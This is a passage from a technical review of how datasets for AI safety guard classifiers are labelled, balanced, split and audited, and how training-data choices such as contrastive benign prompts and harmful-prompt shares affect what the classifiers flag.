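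Rao and colleagues used different labellers for different parts of the dataset. GPT-4 labelled the annotator-written prompts and the synthetic items with responses. People checked 500 of the synthetic items and agreed with GPT-4's prompt labels 92% of the time. The team labelled the in-the-wild prompts with OpenAI's Moderation API, a ready-made classifier, and considered an audit unnecessary. That choice is hard to defend because, in the paper's own results, the API scores an F1 of only 12.1% on WildGuardTest's prompts and 25.4% on the real conversations in ToxicChat. The low scores may be partly due to the API's narrower policy, but a narrower policy makes it more likely that some of the 944 prompts labelled benign are harmful under the policy used for the rest of the dataset.

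Mo and colleagues relabelled all of GuardZoo. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku each classified every sample as safe or unsafe and listed the categories that each unsafe sample violated. The team accepted a label only when all three models gave the same verdict and categories, which happened for 20,133 samples (62%). The team sent the other 12,327 to annotators at a data-labelling company, who had the category definitions and examples from the original datasets.

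This arrangement reserves human review for the hard cases, but it does not catch errors that all three models make. Models from different companies may well share some errors, such as missing the same slang term. Models alone decided most of GuardZoo's labels, although Mo and colleagues call the dataset "human-annotated".

Teams differ most in what they do when models disagree. GuardZoo sends the sample to people. *SingGuard* (2026), which describes a guard classifier for text and images, first maps existing labels and has a model confirm them. For unlabelled data and hard cases, it uses several models and keeps a sample only if they agree. This filtering gives cleaner labels but discards many of the borderline prompts that a classifier most needs in its training data.

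*DT-Guard* keeps some of those prompts under a separate label. A single model, GLM-5.1, relabeled each item. If the new safety label contradicted the original, the model judged the item three more times. If those judgments were unanimous, experts reviewed the proposed correction, and if they were split, the item was labeled "borderline". The borderline label therefore records that GLM-5.1 was inconsistent, which is a useful sign of difficulty but does not show that people disagree about the policy.

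### Balancing the classes

A mixed dataset usually has too many examples of one class, which a team can correct by removing examples, adding others or setting quotas. DT-Guard aimed for 5.5 parts safe to 4 parts unsafe and 0.5 parts borderline. Reaching that ratio and evening out the risk categories reduced the dataset from 1,121,574 relabelled samples to 811,897, removing more than a quarter of the data that had passed quality checks.

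Adding examples avoids this loss but may provide little new information. *Reflex-Guard* uses 315 harmful prompts in Bengali for testing and raises the number to 800 by paraphrasing them. The larger set can test whether the classifier still works when prompts are reworded, but it contains at most 315 different requests.

Quotas can also apply to sources. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar took prompts from each source in turn until they had 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless ones. AIR-Bench and Do-Not-Answer supplied 337 harmful prompts each, while JailbreakBench supplied 42. This method prevents one large collection from dominating the dataset, the way WildJailbreak dominates GuardSet, but it leaves much of a large source unused.

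A dataset can have equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts overall even if its parts are unbalanced. WildGuardTrain's synthetic adversarial prompts are almost evenly split, with 15,778 harmful and 15,750 benign, but 73% of its synthetic direct prompts are harmful (16,513 harmful and 6,017 benign). The annotator-written prompts are 78% benign, which brings the overall numbers closer together. A classifier could exploit the difference between the direct and annotator-written prompts by recognising GPT-4's style in the direct ones. Balancing each part separately would remove that clue, but Rao and colleagues would have had to generate about 10,500 more benign direct prompts or discard as many harmful ones.

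### Keeping test data apart

The simplest way to make a test set is to divide each source into training and test portions. WildGuardTest contains 1,725 prompt-response pairs from the same synthetic process as the training data, and three annotators gave each pair new labels. It tests whether the classifier learned the task, but not how well it handles unfamiliar kinds of prompts, because the training and test prompts share GPT-4's style and the same adversarial tricks. Rao and colleagues do not say whether they kept each direct prompt and its adversarial rewrite in the same portion. They also used public benchmarks, but one of them, AegisSafetyTest, is the test portion of a dataset whose training prompts are in WildGuardTrain.

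SingGuard follows a similar rule for public datasets, using the official training or development portion for training and the official test portion for testing. This allows training on every source but can't measure how the classifier handles a new one. Mo and colleagues instead reserved two whole sources, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation dataset, as an outside test. This kept 6,663 samples, including nearly 5,000 real conversations, out of training. They split the other seven sources into 80% for training and 20% for testing.

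In these records, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar separate training and test data most carefully. They put near-duplicates, rewrites and the prompts behind those rewrites into "leak groups", and assign each whole group to either training or testing. Their software then checks that no group appears in both. One test set has 410 harmful and 638 harmless prompts from sources absent from their smallest training set, which has 200 examples per model. Their larger training sets include some of those sources, so they never use this test set for anything trained on the larger sets. A source is therefore held out only in relation to a particular training set, and a reader has to check the sources of both the training set and the test set.

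Datasets with different names can share prompts. Li and colleagues held out AdvBench, SALAD-Bench, SimpleSafetyTests and WildJailbreak, but their main pool includes JailbreakBench and StrongREJECT, which both reuse AdvBench prompts. WildJailbreak comes from WildTeaming, which collected some of its jailbreak tactics from WildChat, another source in the main pool. Li and colleagues put the held-out sources through the same deduplication process but do not say whether they compared them with the main pool, so some of the "unseen" prompts could be copies of prompts in that pool.

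GuardSet has a similar weakness. Huang and colleagues trained on AdvBench and JailbreakBench and tested on HarmBench, which may share some behaviours with JailbreakBench. They assigned data carefully within each source but do not report removing duplicates across sources.

### What the records leave out

Many guard classifiers have no public record of how their training data was put together. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists the training data of the classifiers it compares. The entries for Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma models all include "in-house data", and those for Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4 have no sample counts.

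Published records also omit details that would help readers judge how a dataset was assembled. Li and colleagues explain how they removed near-duplicates, but not what threshold they used, how many prompts they removed or how many remained from each source. Mo and colleagues record no deduplication for GuardZoo, even though two of its sources, WildGuardMix and BeaverTails, both draw on HH-RLHF. The same prompt could therefore appear in both the 80% and the 20% portions of GuardZoo's main split.

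DT-Guard's data section gives totals for every stage but lists six kinds of safety data without naming the datasets. The totals are also hard to reconcile with the procedure. Relabelling reduced 1,918,565 items to 1,121,574, a loss of 796,991, yet the described rules remove only items on which experts rejected the model's correction. Either experts reviewed about 800,000 items or, more plausibly, the section omits another filter.

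Papers can also disagree about what a dataset contains. Huang and colleagues' table of test data lists all 1,725 WildGuardTest prompts as harmless, but Rao and colleagues count 945 benign prompts and 754 harmful ones in that set. If Huang and colleagues' labels match their table, a classifier that correctly flags the harmful prompts would be marked wrong. The mistake may be only in the table, but confirming that would require checking the data file.

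## What audits find inside the datasets: duplicates, loaded wording and wrong labels

Recent audits of the datasets' entries have measured how much the requests in AdvBench and HarmBench repeat one another, how those requests are worded, and how far people agree with the labels in WildGuardMix, BeaverTails and ToxicChat.

### Near-duplicates in AdvBench and HarmBench

Golchin and Wetter, of the data-labelling company Labelbox, compared every pair of prompts within AdvBench (134,940 pairs from 520 prompts) and within HarmBench. They counted a prompt as a duplicate if its similarity to at least one other prompt reached a threshold, and repeated the count at thresholds from 0.7 to 0.99.

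Such counts need a baseline, because prompts on related topics resemble one another even when nobody has copied anything. Golchin and Wetter used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, as their baseline and drew a sample from it the same size as each safety dataset. The sizes have to be equal because a larger set contains many more pairs that could match.

| | AdvBench | GSM8K sample | HarmBench | GSM8K sample |
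|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique at a threshold of 0.85 | About 11% | Nearly 94% | 84% | 96.5% |
| Threshold needed for 85% to be unique | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.80 |

At a similarity threshold of 0.95, over 45% of AdvBench's prompts had a near-identical partner, and at 0.99 over 11% did. HarmBench is much less repetitive, but at 0.85, 16% of its prompts were duplicates, more than four times the share in the mathematics sample (3.5%).

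GSM8K may be a demanding baseline in one respect, although Golchin and Wetter call it lenient because nobody expects school problems to be especially varied. Each problem is a small story with its own people, objects and numbers, while an AdvBench prompt is a single short command that can easily share most of its words with another. Some of the gap at 0.85 may therefore come from the form of the prompts. That explanation is less convincing at 0.95 and above, where the prompts are nearly identical.

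The 11% figure implies that AdvBench's 520 prompts contain between 58 and about 288 different requests. It counts the 57 prompts that belong to no group, and each group among the other 463 adds one more request. The total would be 58 if those 463 prompts formed a single group, and about 288 if nearly all of them were in pairs.

Duplicates distort a score because they give one request extra weight. Suppose a set of 100 prompts includes 40 versions of one request, and a model refuses all 40 and half of the other 60. Its refusal rate is 70%. But the set contains only 61 distinct requests, of which the model refused 31, or about 51%. Golchin and Wetter warn that duplicates make models look safer than they are, as in this example, but the error can go the other way. If the model had answered all 40 versions of the repeated request, its refusal rate would have been 30% by prompt and about 49% by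 distinct request.

### Loaded wording

Much of the repetition comes from a small set of phrases. Golchin and Wetter combined the two datasets and plotted the 40 most frequent single words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases. Many of these are loaded. "Steal" is alarming by itself, and "commit" becomes alarming in "commit identity theft" or "commit insider trading". The words in "without getting caught" are harmless individually, but together they show that the user is planning something wrong.

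Someone who wants help with fraud has good reason not to call it fraud, so a prompt that names the crime may test only whether a model recognises the word. When Golchin and Wetter reworded AdvBench prompts in neutral language, models that had refused nearly all the originals answered most of the new versions. A high refusal rate on AdvBench is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse the same requests in neutral language.

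The claim that these prompts are unrealistic has less support. Golchin and Wetter counted phrases in the two datasets but did not count the same phrases in real conversations. Citing earlier work on attacks, they argue that even unskilled attackers avoid such language. But people in distress, who aren't attackers, may ask bluntly for something dangerous. Researchers also often run AdvBench and HarmBench prompts through an attack method that disguises them, so the prompt the model receives may not contain the loaded wording.

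"Steal" can serve as a sign of harm for a guard classifier only if the word is rare among the harmless prompts in the training mixture. AdvBench has no harmless prompts, so its phrase counts can't show whether that is true. An auditor would have to count the same phrases in both the harmful and harmless prompts of the finished mixture, including contrastive benign prompts.

### How closely annotators agree

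Checking labels is harder than checking for duplicates because there is no set of known correct labels to compare against. Auditors usually start by checking whether several people give the same item the same label. For WildGuardTest, Rao and colleagues measured agreement among the three annotators who labelled each pair. They also audited 500 training items by comparing GPT-4's labels with the majority vote of human annotators.

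| Label | Agreement among annotators (Fleiss' kappa) | GPT-4's agreement with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt harm | 0.55 | 92% |
| Response harm | 0.50 | 82% |
| Refusal | 0.72 | 95% |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

*P*ₒ is the share of annotator pairs who agree, averaged over the items. *P*ₑ is the share of pairs who would agree if annotators assigned labels at random in the same overall proportions. Perfect agreement gives a score of 1.

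About 44% of WildGuardTest's prompts are labeled harmful, so the agreement expected by chance, *P*ₑ, is roughly 0.44² + 0.56², or 0.51. A kappa of 0.55 therefore implies that two annotators agreed on about 78% of prompts. If every annotator chose either harmful or harmless, all three agreed on about two thirds of the prompts and split two to one on the rest. The average annotator would then match the majority label about 89% of the time. A classifier that scored 95% would match it more often than the average annotator did, so a gap of a few points between two strong classifiers is weak evidence that the higher-scoring one follows the policy better.

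A low kappa can also accompany a high rate of agreement. In *CourtGuard*, Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) had three people judge chatbot responses from nine sources, most of them methods for getting past a model's refusals. The annotators were unanimous on 83% of responses for one method, AutoDAN, with a kappa of 0.773. For another, DAN, they were unanimous on 92%, but kappa was only 0.527. With three labels per response, the two DAN figures are consistent only if about 94% of the labels were the same. Annotators who nearly always choose the same label will often agree by chance, and kappa discounts the agreement expected by chance.

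GPT-4's percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, so they look better than the kappas beside them. They also come from different items. At the audited rates, GPT-4 and a human majority would disagree about prompt harm for roughly 1,400 of WildGuardTrain's 17,821 synthetic prompts with responses, and about response harm for about 6,400 of the 35,642 responses. Not all of these would be GPT-4's mistakes, since the majority can be wrong too. Both measures suggest that recognising a refusal is easier than judging whether a response is harmful, for both people and models.

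### Relabelling BeaverTails and ToxicChat

Suleymanov and colleagues changed labels in existing datasets with the help of their tool, CourtGuard. It has one language model argue that a chatbot's response breaks a written policy, a second defend the response and a third decide. The policies came from OpenAI and from MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks. When CourtGuard's verdict contradicted a dataset's label, three people reviewed the item and changed the label only if all three agreed with CourtGuard's reasoning.

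This procedure reversed 22 of 150 BeaverTails labels (14.67%) and 39 of 270 ToxicChat labels (14.44%). The samples are small, and the way Suleymanov and colleagues selected items for review makes these rates hard to interpret as error rates. Nobody reviewed items on which CourtGuard agreed with the dataset, so any errors the two shared went unnoticed. The reviewers were also judging an argument for changing each label, which may have swayed them towards reversing it. A blind review would have included items on which CourtGuard and the dataset agreed, and hidden both verdicts from the reviewers.

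The selection also favours CourtGuard in the new scores, because every changed label turns one of its apparent errors into a correct answer. One version's accuracy rose from 72% to 86% on ToxicChat and from 75% to 89% on BeaverTails, and each gain almost exactly matches the share of labels changed. The new scores are therefore poor evidence that CourtGuard is better than its rivals.

WildGuard's results provide a useful check on the new labels, because WildGuard was not used to choose which items to review. Its accuracy still rose from 66% to 77% on ToxicChat and from 80% to 89% on BeaverTails, so it must have matched the new label on roughly 34 of the 39 ToxicChat items and 18 of the 22 BeaverTails items. The reviewers also left the labels in some datasets unchanged. On XSTest, which pairs alarming but safe prompts with unsafe ones, no classifier's reported accuracy changed.

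### Errors and honest disagreements

Some of the original BeaverTails labels look like clear errors. In one exchange, the prompt is about foxglove, and the response describes it as a garden plant that has been used to treat heart conditions and is toxic in large amounts. Another exchange is about what share of American taxi drivers are men. Annotators labeled both "unsafe", most likely because they reacted to a sensitive topic, but neither seems unsafe under any sensible policy.

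Other label changes are harder to defend, even though all three reviewers agreed on them. In a HarmBench example, a user asks how to find chop shops, garages that take stolen cars apart, in Los Angeles. The quoted part of the response suggests contacting the police and the motor vehicle department and asking at junkyards. The reviewers changed the response's label from safe to unsafe because it gave "actionable guidance". Another reader could reasonably consider it safe because it refers the user to the police. The reviewers all applied the same strict policy, so their agreement does not rule out an error.

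Most of the ToxicChat changes appear to arise because the two sets of labels measure different things. ToxicChat's labels concern toxicity and attempts to trick the chatbot, while CourtGuard's policy concerns the response. Some records have no response, so an abusive message can be toxic in ToxicChat and safe under CourtGuard's policy without either label being wrong. Suleymanov and colleagues acknowledge that the changes "do not imply the original benchmark is 'wrong'", although they also call the differences label noise. The revised ToxicChat labels are unsuitable for training a classifier to screen prompts, because they would teach it that some abusive messages are harmless.

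In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish three reasons for conflicting labels. An annotator may misunderstand or misapply the task, the policy may be ambiguous, or people may hold different values. Better instructions can fix errors with the task, and clearer wording can fix an ambiguous policy. When values differ, someone has to decide whose view the label should represent. Ambiguity and differences in values are hard to separate, since clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

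Oesterling and colleagues inferred each annotator's unwritten policy from their labels, to find out why annotators disagree without asking them for reasons. They first listed concepts that might matter for safety, such as ammunition, or a chatbot changing the subject. They then trained simple models to identify which combinations of concepts led each annotator to answer "unsafe". On labels from language models, the simple models were correct 71% to 83% of the time, so an inferred rule can describe a tendency but may not explain a particular label.

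The team applied this method to DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated the same 350 conversations. Raters were supposed to judge only the chatbot's response. Some misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had responded safely. Others marked a response unsafe because the chatbot had changed the subject without objecting to what the user said. The experts who supplied reference labels considered such responses safe, but the policy did not say whether changing the subject was enough.

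Some differences between groups were about values or expectations. In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat and the chatbot kindly changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennials were more likely than older raters to find this unsafe. College-educated raters objected to a chatbot that recommended tea for a cough, while those with at most a high-school education tended not to. Each example is a single conversation, and Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that age or education caused the difference. Still, a majority vote would record only one answer for each conversation and hide the fact that a group had consistently disagreed.

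Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label BeaverTails responses about drugs and weapons, and found that pairs of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. They estimate that new human annotators could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels across BeaverTails. That estimate is speculative because it assumes that people would disagree as often as the models did, and that the rate for drugs and weapons holds for the whole dataset.

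Overall agreement figures can't separate these causes. A kappa of 0.55 could result from careless labeling or from a vague policy. One way to tell which is to return the disputed items to the same annotators with the relevant policy clause. If they then agree, the first labels probably included mistakes. If they still disagree, the clause is probably unclear or some of them don't accept it.

### When filtering removes the hard cases

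Some dataset makers, including SingGuard's, discard items on which models disagree. *BABELSAFE* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 51,000 queries and responses in 13 language settings, based on AI laws and official guidelines. Five language models from different companies read each item with the relevant rule and called it safe, unsafe or ambiguous. The team kept an item only if at least four models called it safe or at least four called it unsafe, so it discarded even items that all five called ambiguous.

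Suppose such a filter is applied to a pool of 800 clear prompts and 200 borderline ones. Each of the five models judges a clear prompt correctly 98% of the time and a borderline one 65% of the time, and their errors are independent. The filter keeps about 797 of the clear prompts but only 96 of the borderline ones, whose share of the dataset falls from 20% to 11%. About 11 of the remaining borderline prompts have the wrong label because at least four models made the same mistake. A classifier as accurate as one of these models would score 91.4% on the original pool and 94.1% on the filtered one. Real models probably share some errors, as in GuardZoo's case, so more wrong labels would remain than in this example.

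BabelSafe still contains hard items after filtering. The team wrote many responses to fall close to the boundary of a rule, and the best classifier in its tests reached an F1 of only 0.66 on responses. Some of this difficulty seems to come from the labels themselves. Zhao and colleagues asked ten people to judge each of 1,040 retained items. Individual judgments matched the labels 81.6% of the time overall, 88.1% for the simplest queries and 72.6% for the borderline responses. A majority vote among the ten matched 82.7% of the response labels, so individual mistakes explain only part of the gap. The check covered only items that had passed the filter, so it doesn't measure how people would have judged the discarded ones.

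DICES preserves disagreement among raters by keeping disputed items and publishing every vote. Users can then choose a majority label, a stricter rule that flags an item if a substantial minority objects, or the share of raters who objected. This takes far more labeling, since DICES has 123 labels per item and most datasets have one to three.

### From the data to a classifier

Wrong labels in a test set directly affect results. On ToxicChat's original labels, Meta's Llama Guard 4 had an accuracy of 69% and WildGuard 66%. After Suleymanov and colleagues changed 39 labels, both scored 77%. A company choosing between the two classifiers would first have to decide which labels matched its own policy.

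The effect of flawed training data is harder to predict from an audit. A classifier trained on thousands of examples may learn the right distinction despite random labeling mistakes, but if annotators consistently mark any mention of a poison as unsafe, it can learn to do the same. Duplicates give one request more influence during training, but they may do little harm if the rest of the data is varied. Counting how often refusals appear with harmless labels in WildGuardMix does not show whether a classifier relies on that link. To find out, researchers have to train one classifier on the original data and another on a corrected version, keep everything else the same, and compare what the two flag.

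## How training data changes what a classifier flags

When an experiment trains the same model on different datasets, the phrasing, the labelling policy and the share of harmful prompts usually all change at once.

### Real chatbot prompts

In early 2023, most datasets for training toxicity classifiers came from social media or language models. *TOXICCHAT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) argued that classifiers trained on this material would work poorly on chatbot conversations. Social-media users mostly state their views, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a toxic request can look friendly.

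The team sampled the opening messages of conversations on the public demo of Vicuna, an open chatbot, from 30 March to 12 April 2023, and four of the researchers labelled them. On a trial batch of 720 prompts, they agreed 96% of the time and found 7.22% of the prompts toxic. With toxic prompts this rare, chance alone would produce about 87% agreement. If the 96% is an average over pairs of annotators, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.71, higher than WildGuardTest's 0.55.

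To save work, Lin and colleagues scored prompts with Perspective API, a ready-made toxicity scorer, and counted those with a very low score as non-toxic without reading them. This rule missed one of 48 toxic prompts in the trial. It covered 4,668 of the first 7,599 prompts, and the researchers labelled the other 2,931 by hand, and later another 2,756. After they removed unsuitable items, ToxicChat had 10,166 prompts, of which 7.10% are toxic and 1.75% try to trick the chatbot into producing toxic content. The 7.10% figure comes from two weeks of 2023 on one research demo, whose users may behave differently from those of a commercial chatbot.

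Lin and colleagues then trained RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on each of six older datasets, on all six combined and on half of ToxicChat. They tested every version on prompts from the other half. The figures are percentages, averaged over five training runs:

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 | Share of trick prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieReview | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
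| HSTA | 22.6 | 15.9 | 18.6 | 7.9 |
| Jigsaw | 57.1 | 19.0 | 28.4 | 4.7 |
| ToxiGen | 20.4 | 61.3 | 30.5 | 80.0 |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 36.9 | 67.5 | 47.7 | 37.7 |
| ConvAbuse | 59.5 | 46.7 | 51.6 | 32.3 |
| All six combined | 50.2 | 37.2 | 42.7 | 5.1 |
| ToxicChat | 75.9 | 68.7 | 72.1 | 83.5 |

Among the older datasets, ConvAbuse, a collection of abusive messages to conversational systems, gave the best result. This fits the team's argument, because the other five contain no conversations with a chatbot. The version trained on all six datasets combined scored lower than the versions trained on ConvAbuse or RealToxicityPrompts alone. It caught only 5.1% of the trick prompts, while the ToxiGen version caught 80%. But the ToxiGen version was hardly usable, because about four in five of the prompts it flagged were harmless.

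The version trained on ToxicChat had advantages besides familiar phrasing. The same researchers labelled its training and test prompts, so it could learn their idea of toxicity, and toxic prompts were as common in its training data as in the test. The gap of about 20 points between the ToxicChat and ConvAbuse versions therefore reflects all of these differences.

A similar pattern appears in much larger models. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained LR-Guard separately on Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix and ToxicChat. LR-Guard adds small trainable parts to Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights stay fixed. It processes each prompt together with 32 learned tokens: eight for the best harmless reading, eight for the best harmful reading and 16 for weighing the two. During training, it also learns to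 imitate a teacher model that writes out this reasoning. Each version of LR-Guard has a teacher trained on the same dataset as that version, so the comparison includes the dataset's effect on both the teacher and LR-Guard.

These are the F1 scores, averaged over three training runs:

| Training data | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuardMix test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
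| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Each version does best on the test set from its own source, leading by about six points on Aegis 2.0 and WildGuardMix and by 13 on ToxicChat. Islam and colleagues also list results for the teacher and two sizes of a smaller classifier, all trained on the same three datasets, and in every case the version trained on matching data does best.

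On the WildGuardMix test, changing LR-Guard's training data changes its score by 15 points, while the four designs trained on WildGuardMix differ by only about two. Design matters more on ToxicChat, where the four designs trained on matching data score between 68.7 and 83.7. A company that compares guard classifiers on one test set may therefore learn mostly which ones were trained on data similar to that test set.

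### What each part of a mixture contributes

Dataset builders mix sources partly to avoid depending on any one of them. This seems to work when the mixture includes the right kind of prompt. LatentGuard-8B, another guard classifier in Islam and colleagues' comparison, was trained on a mixture that includes Aegis, WildGuard and ToxicChat data. It scores 88.3 on WildGuardMix and 81.2 on ToxicChat, close to the best LR-Guard version on each, but no single LR-Guard version does well on both. The classifiers also differ in design, so the comparison is not a controlled test of mixing. The poor result of the six-source mixture in 2023 is still consistent with the idea that the right prompts matter, because that mixture had no requests to a modern chatbot.

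Rao and colleagues tested the parts of a mixture more directly. They removed one source at a time from WildGuardTrain and retrained WildGuard on the rest. The table gives F1 scores:

| Source removed | Approximate items removed | Prompts, five public tests | Prompts, WildGuardTest | Adversarial prompts, WildGuardTest | Responses, four public tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 86.1 | 88.9 | 85.5 | 82.4 |
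| Synthetic adversarial | 40,400 | 84.6 | 84.4 | 77.1 | 78.6 |
| Synthetic direct | 31,500 | 83.6 | 89.8 | 85.7 | 81.3 |
| In-the-wild | 1,900 | 83.9 | 88.7 | 84.6 | 81.9 |
| Annotator-written | 9,500 | 84.8 | 86.8 | 84.5 | 76.4 |

Removing the in-the-wild prompts, which make up only 2% of the training items, lowers WildGuard's F1 on ToxicChat from 70.8 to 60.5. Scores on the other four public prompt tests barely change, so ToxicChat accounts for nearly all of the drop in the five-test average. Many of the in-the-wild labels may be wrong, since they come from OpenAI's Moderation API, so the benefit may come more from real users' phrasing than from accurate labels.

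Removing the synthetic adversarial items, almost half of the dataset, lowers the score on WildGuardTest's adversarial prompts by 8.4 points. Removing the synthetic direct items lowers the average score on public benchmarks by 2.5 points but slightly raises the score on WildGuardTest. A builder who checked only WildGuardTest could have discarded the direct items as useless.

Although the annotator-written items contain only prompts, removing them lowers the average score for judging responses by six points. A version that Rao and colleagues trained only to judge responses also scored 76.4, which suggests that labelled prompts help a classifier judge responses. Overlap with the test data may also contribute, since most of the annotator-written prompts come from HH-RLHF, as do some of the prompts in BeaverTails, one of the four response tests.

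Rao and colleagues' figures support the claim that each source helps on some tests, but not their stronger conclusion that each is essential for high performance across tasks. Without the in-the-wild prompts, for example, WildGuard's score for judging WildGuardTest's responses rises from 75.4 to 76.5. They report one score per version with no range of error, so changes of about a point could be due to chance.

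Removing any source also makes the dataset smaller and changes its mix of labels. The annotator-written prompts are mostly benign, so removing them raises the share of harmful prompts in the training data. A cleaner experiment would replace the removed prompts with the same number from the remaining sources and keep the share of harmful prompts fixed.

### The share of harmful prompts

Part of the reason scores on ToxicChat tend to be lower than those on WildGuardTest is simply that toxic prompts are rare in it. For a classifier with recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, on data in which a share *p* of the prompts is harmful:

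Precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

With 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, the results are:

| Share of harmful prompts | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.92 |
| 7.1%, as in ToxicChat | 58% | 0.70 |
| 1% | 15% | 0.26 |

At ToxicChat's rate, 10,000 prompts would include 710 toxic ones, of which the classifier would flag 639. It would also flag about 465 of the 9,290 harmless prompts. Restoring 95% precision without losing recall would require cutting its false positive rate from 5% to about 0.4%.

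A classifier that would score an F1 of 92 on a balanced test can therefore score 70 on ToxicChat. But the rarity of toxic prompts cannot explain why LR-Guard's three versions scored differently on ToxicChat, because all three were tested on the same prompts.

The share of harmful prompts in the training data has an effect of its own, because it influences the scores a classifier gives. Suppose that half of the training prompts are harmful and that a classifier's score *s* is an accurate probability of harm for that mix. In traffic where the harmful share is *p*, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a prompt with this score is harmful:

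*s*/(1 − *s*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

At 7.1%, the second factor is about 0.076. A prompt that scores 0.5 then has only a 7.1% chance of being harmful, and a prompt must score 0.93 to have an even chance. An operator who keeps the threshold at 0.5 will block many prompts that are probably harmless. Raising the threshold corrects this without retraining, but the classifier will then miss more harmful prompts. The calculation assumes that harmful and harmless prompts in the traffic each resemble their counterparts in the training data. Mixed datasets often violate this assumption, so an operator should set the threshold using a labelled sample of real traffic.

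The proportion of harmful prompts in the training data may explain some of LR-Guard's results. If Islam and colleagues kept ToxicChat's natural proportions for training, the version trained on ToxicChat had few harmful examples. That would make it less likely to flag prompts, which would help on ToxicChat's own test but lead it to flag too few prompts on WildGuardMix, where harmful prompts are common. F1 alone can't show whether this happened, because a classifier that flags too many prompts can get the same score as one that flags too few.

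### Contrastive benign prompts

Balancing the classes does not stop a classifier from relying on alarming words. Contrastive benign prompts are meant to prevent this.

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report from the company Astroware AI, describes two guard classifiers built around this idea. Their training data follow a written policy with 2,940 subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, the policy lists words that harmful and legitimate requests share, and the legitimate requests that are easiest to confuse with harmful ones. The arson entry, for instance, lists "accelerant" as a shared word and analyzing a fire-investigation report as a legitimate use.

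A language model then writes a harmful request and a harmless counterpart together. They share a topic, have similar vocabulary and style, and differ only in intent. The harmless prompt takes one of nine legitimate angles, such as law, history, journalism or clinical work. If "accelerant" is equally common in harmful and harmless prompts, the classifier can't use the word alone to predict the label. The developers apply role-play and other disguises to both kinds of prompt for the same reason. They also keep each pair, with all its rewrites and translations, in the same portion of the data, so that a test prompt's counterpart is never in the training set.

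*HaloGuard 1.0* distinguishes two kinds of false positive. A boundary false positive is a harmless prompt close to a harmful topic, such as a question about how treaties define chemical weapons. A baseline false positive is an everyday prompt that the classifier flags because of its tone or formatting. Paired prompts address the boundary cases but include few ordinary requests, so the developers added a separate set of prompts about cooking, programming, schoolwork and other everyday topics. The corpus has 1,259,451 records, of which 35% are harmful, 48% are harmless but close to a harmful topic, and 17% are ordinary.

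The 0.8-billion-parameter model averages an F1 of 90.9 over seven prompt tests, compared with 87.0 for its strongest competitor, PolyGuard-Qwen. It catches 90.5% of harmful prompts and flags 4.3% of harmless ones. The results for the 4-billion-parameter model are inconsistent. In one table it catches 92.2% of harmful prompts and flags 4.7% of harmless ones, while in another the figures are 90.4% and 3.5%. Both tables imply a small improvement in F1 over the smaller model, but in the first it comes from catching more harmful prompts and in the second from flagging fewer harmless ones.

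These scores do not show how much the pairs contributed, because the report includes no results for a version trained without them. HaloGuard also differs from the other classifiers in its base model, policy and training set size. Its developers used prompts from the training portions of WildGuard, Aegis and ToxicChat as style models and hard examples, which probably improves its scores on the tests from those sources.

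The low false positive rate also depends on the test. In the developers' own multilingual evaluation, the smaller model misses 0.3% of harmful English prompts but flags 22.1% of harmless ones. Labelling errors are unlikely to explain most false positives on the main English tests. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that only 3% of the false positives reviewed under the developers' own policy were judged to be dataset errors.

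*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) provides a more controlled test of the technique, though for detectors of prompt injection rather than harmful requests. Shire and Kim trained detectors with and without extra benign prompts that resemble injections. They then measured false positives on harmless prompts they had curated to resemble attacks and on harmless security-related prompts from public collections.

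The extra training prompts nearly eliminated false positives on the curated set but left most of those on the public prompts. The result was similar for both language models that Shire and Kim fine-tuned, and a larger supply of extra prompts did not close the gap. Performance on ordinary test data did not measurably decline. Even with an adjusted threshold, no detector they trained could reach an F1 of 0.95 while keeping false positives on the public prompts at or below 10%.

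The detectors probably learned to recognise the style of the added prompts as well as the intended distinction. The same could happen with harmful-prompt classifiers, since one language model often writes all the contrastive prompts in a dataset. HaloGuard's developers tried to prevent this by imitating real prompts, but they would need to compare it with a version without the pairs to show how well this worked. Shire and Kim did not test whether benign training prompts from the same public collections would solve the problem. Builders can at least test on real users' harmless questions about sensitive topics, because a curated test set could make an incomplete remedy look complete.

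### Accidental clues to the label

Adding data to only one class can teach a classifier to rely on an irrelevant feature, even when every label is correct. HaloGuard's developers found this in an early multilingual version. They had translated only the harmful prompts, so in the training data a non-Latin script was a strong sign of harm. The classifier flagged harmless sentences in such scripts with near certainty, including the Chinese for "the weather is nice today".

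They responded by translating the harmless counterparts as well, but the released model still flags many harmless prompts in some languages. The smaller version flags 22.5% of harmless prompts in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, about the same as in English, but 68.5% in Indic languages and 62.7% in Southeast Asian ones.

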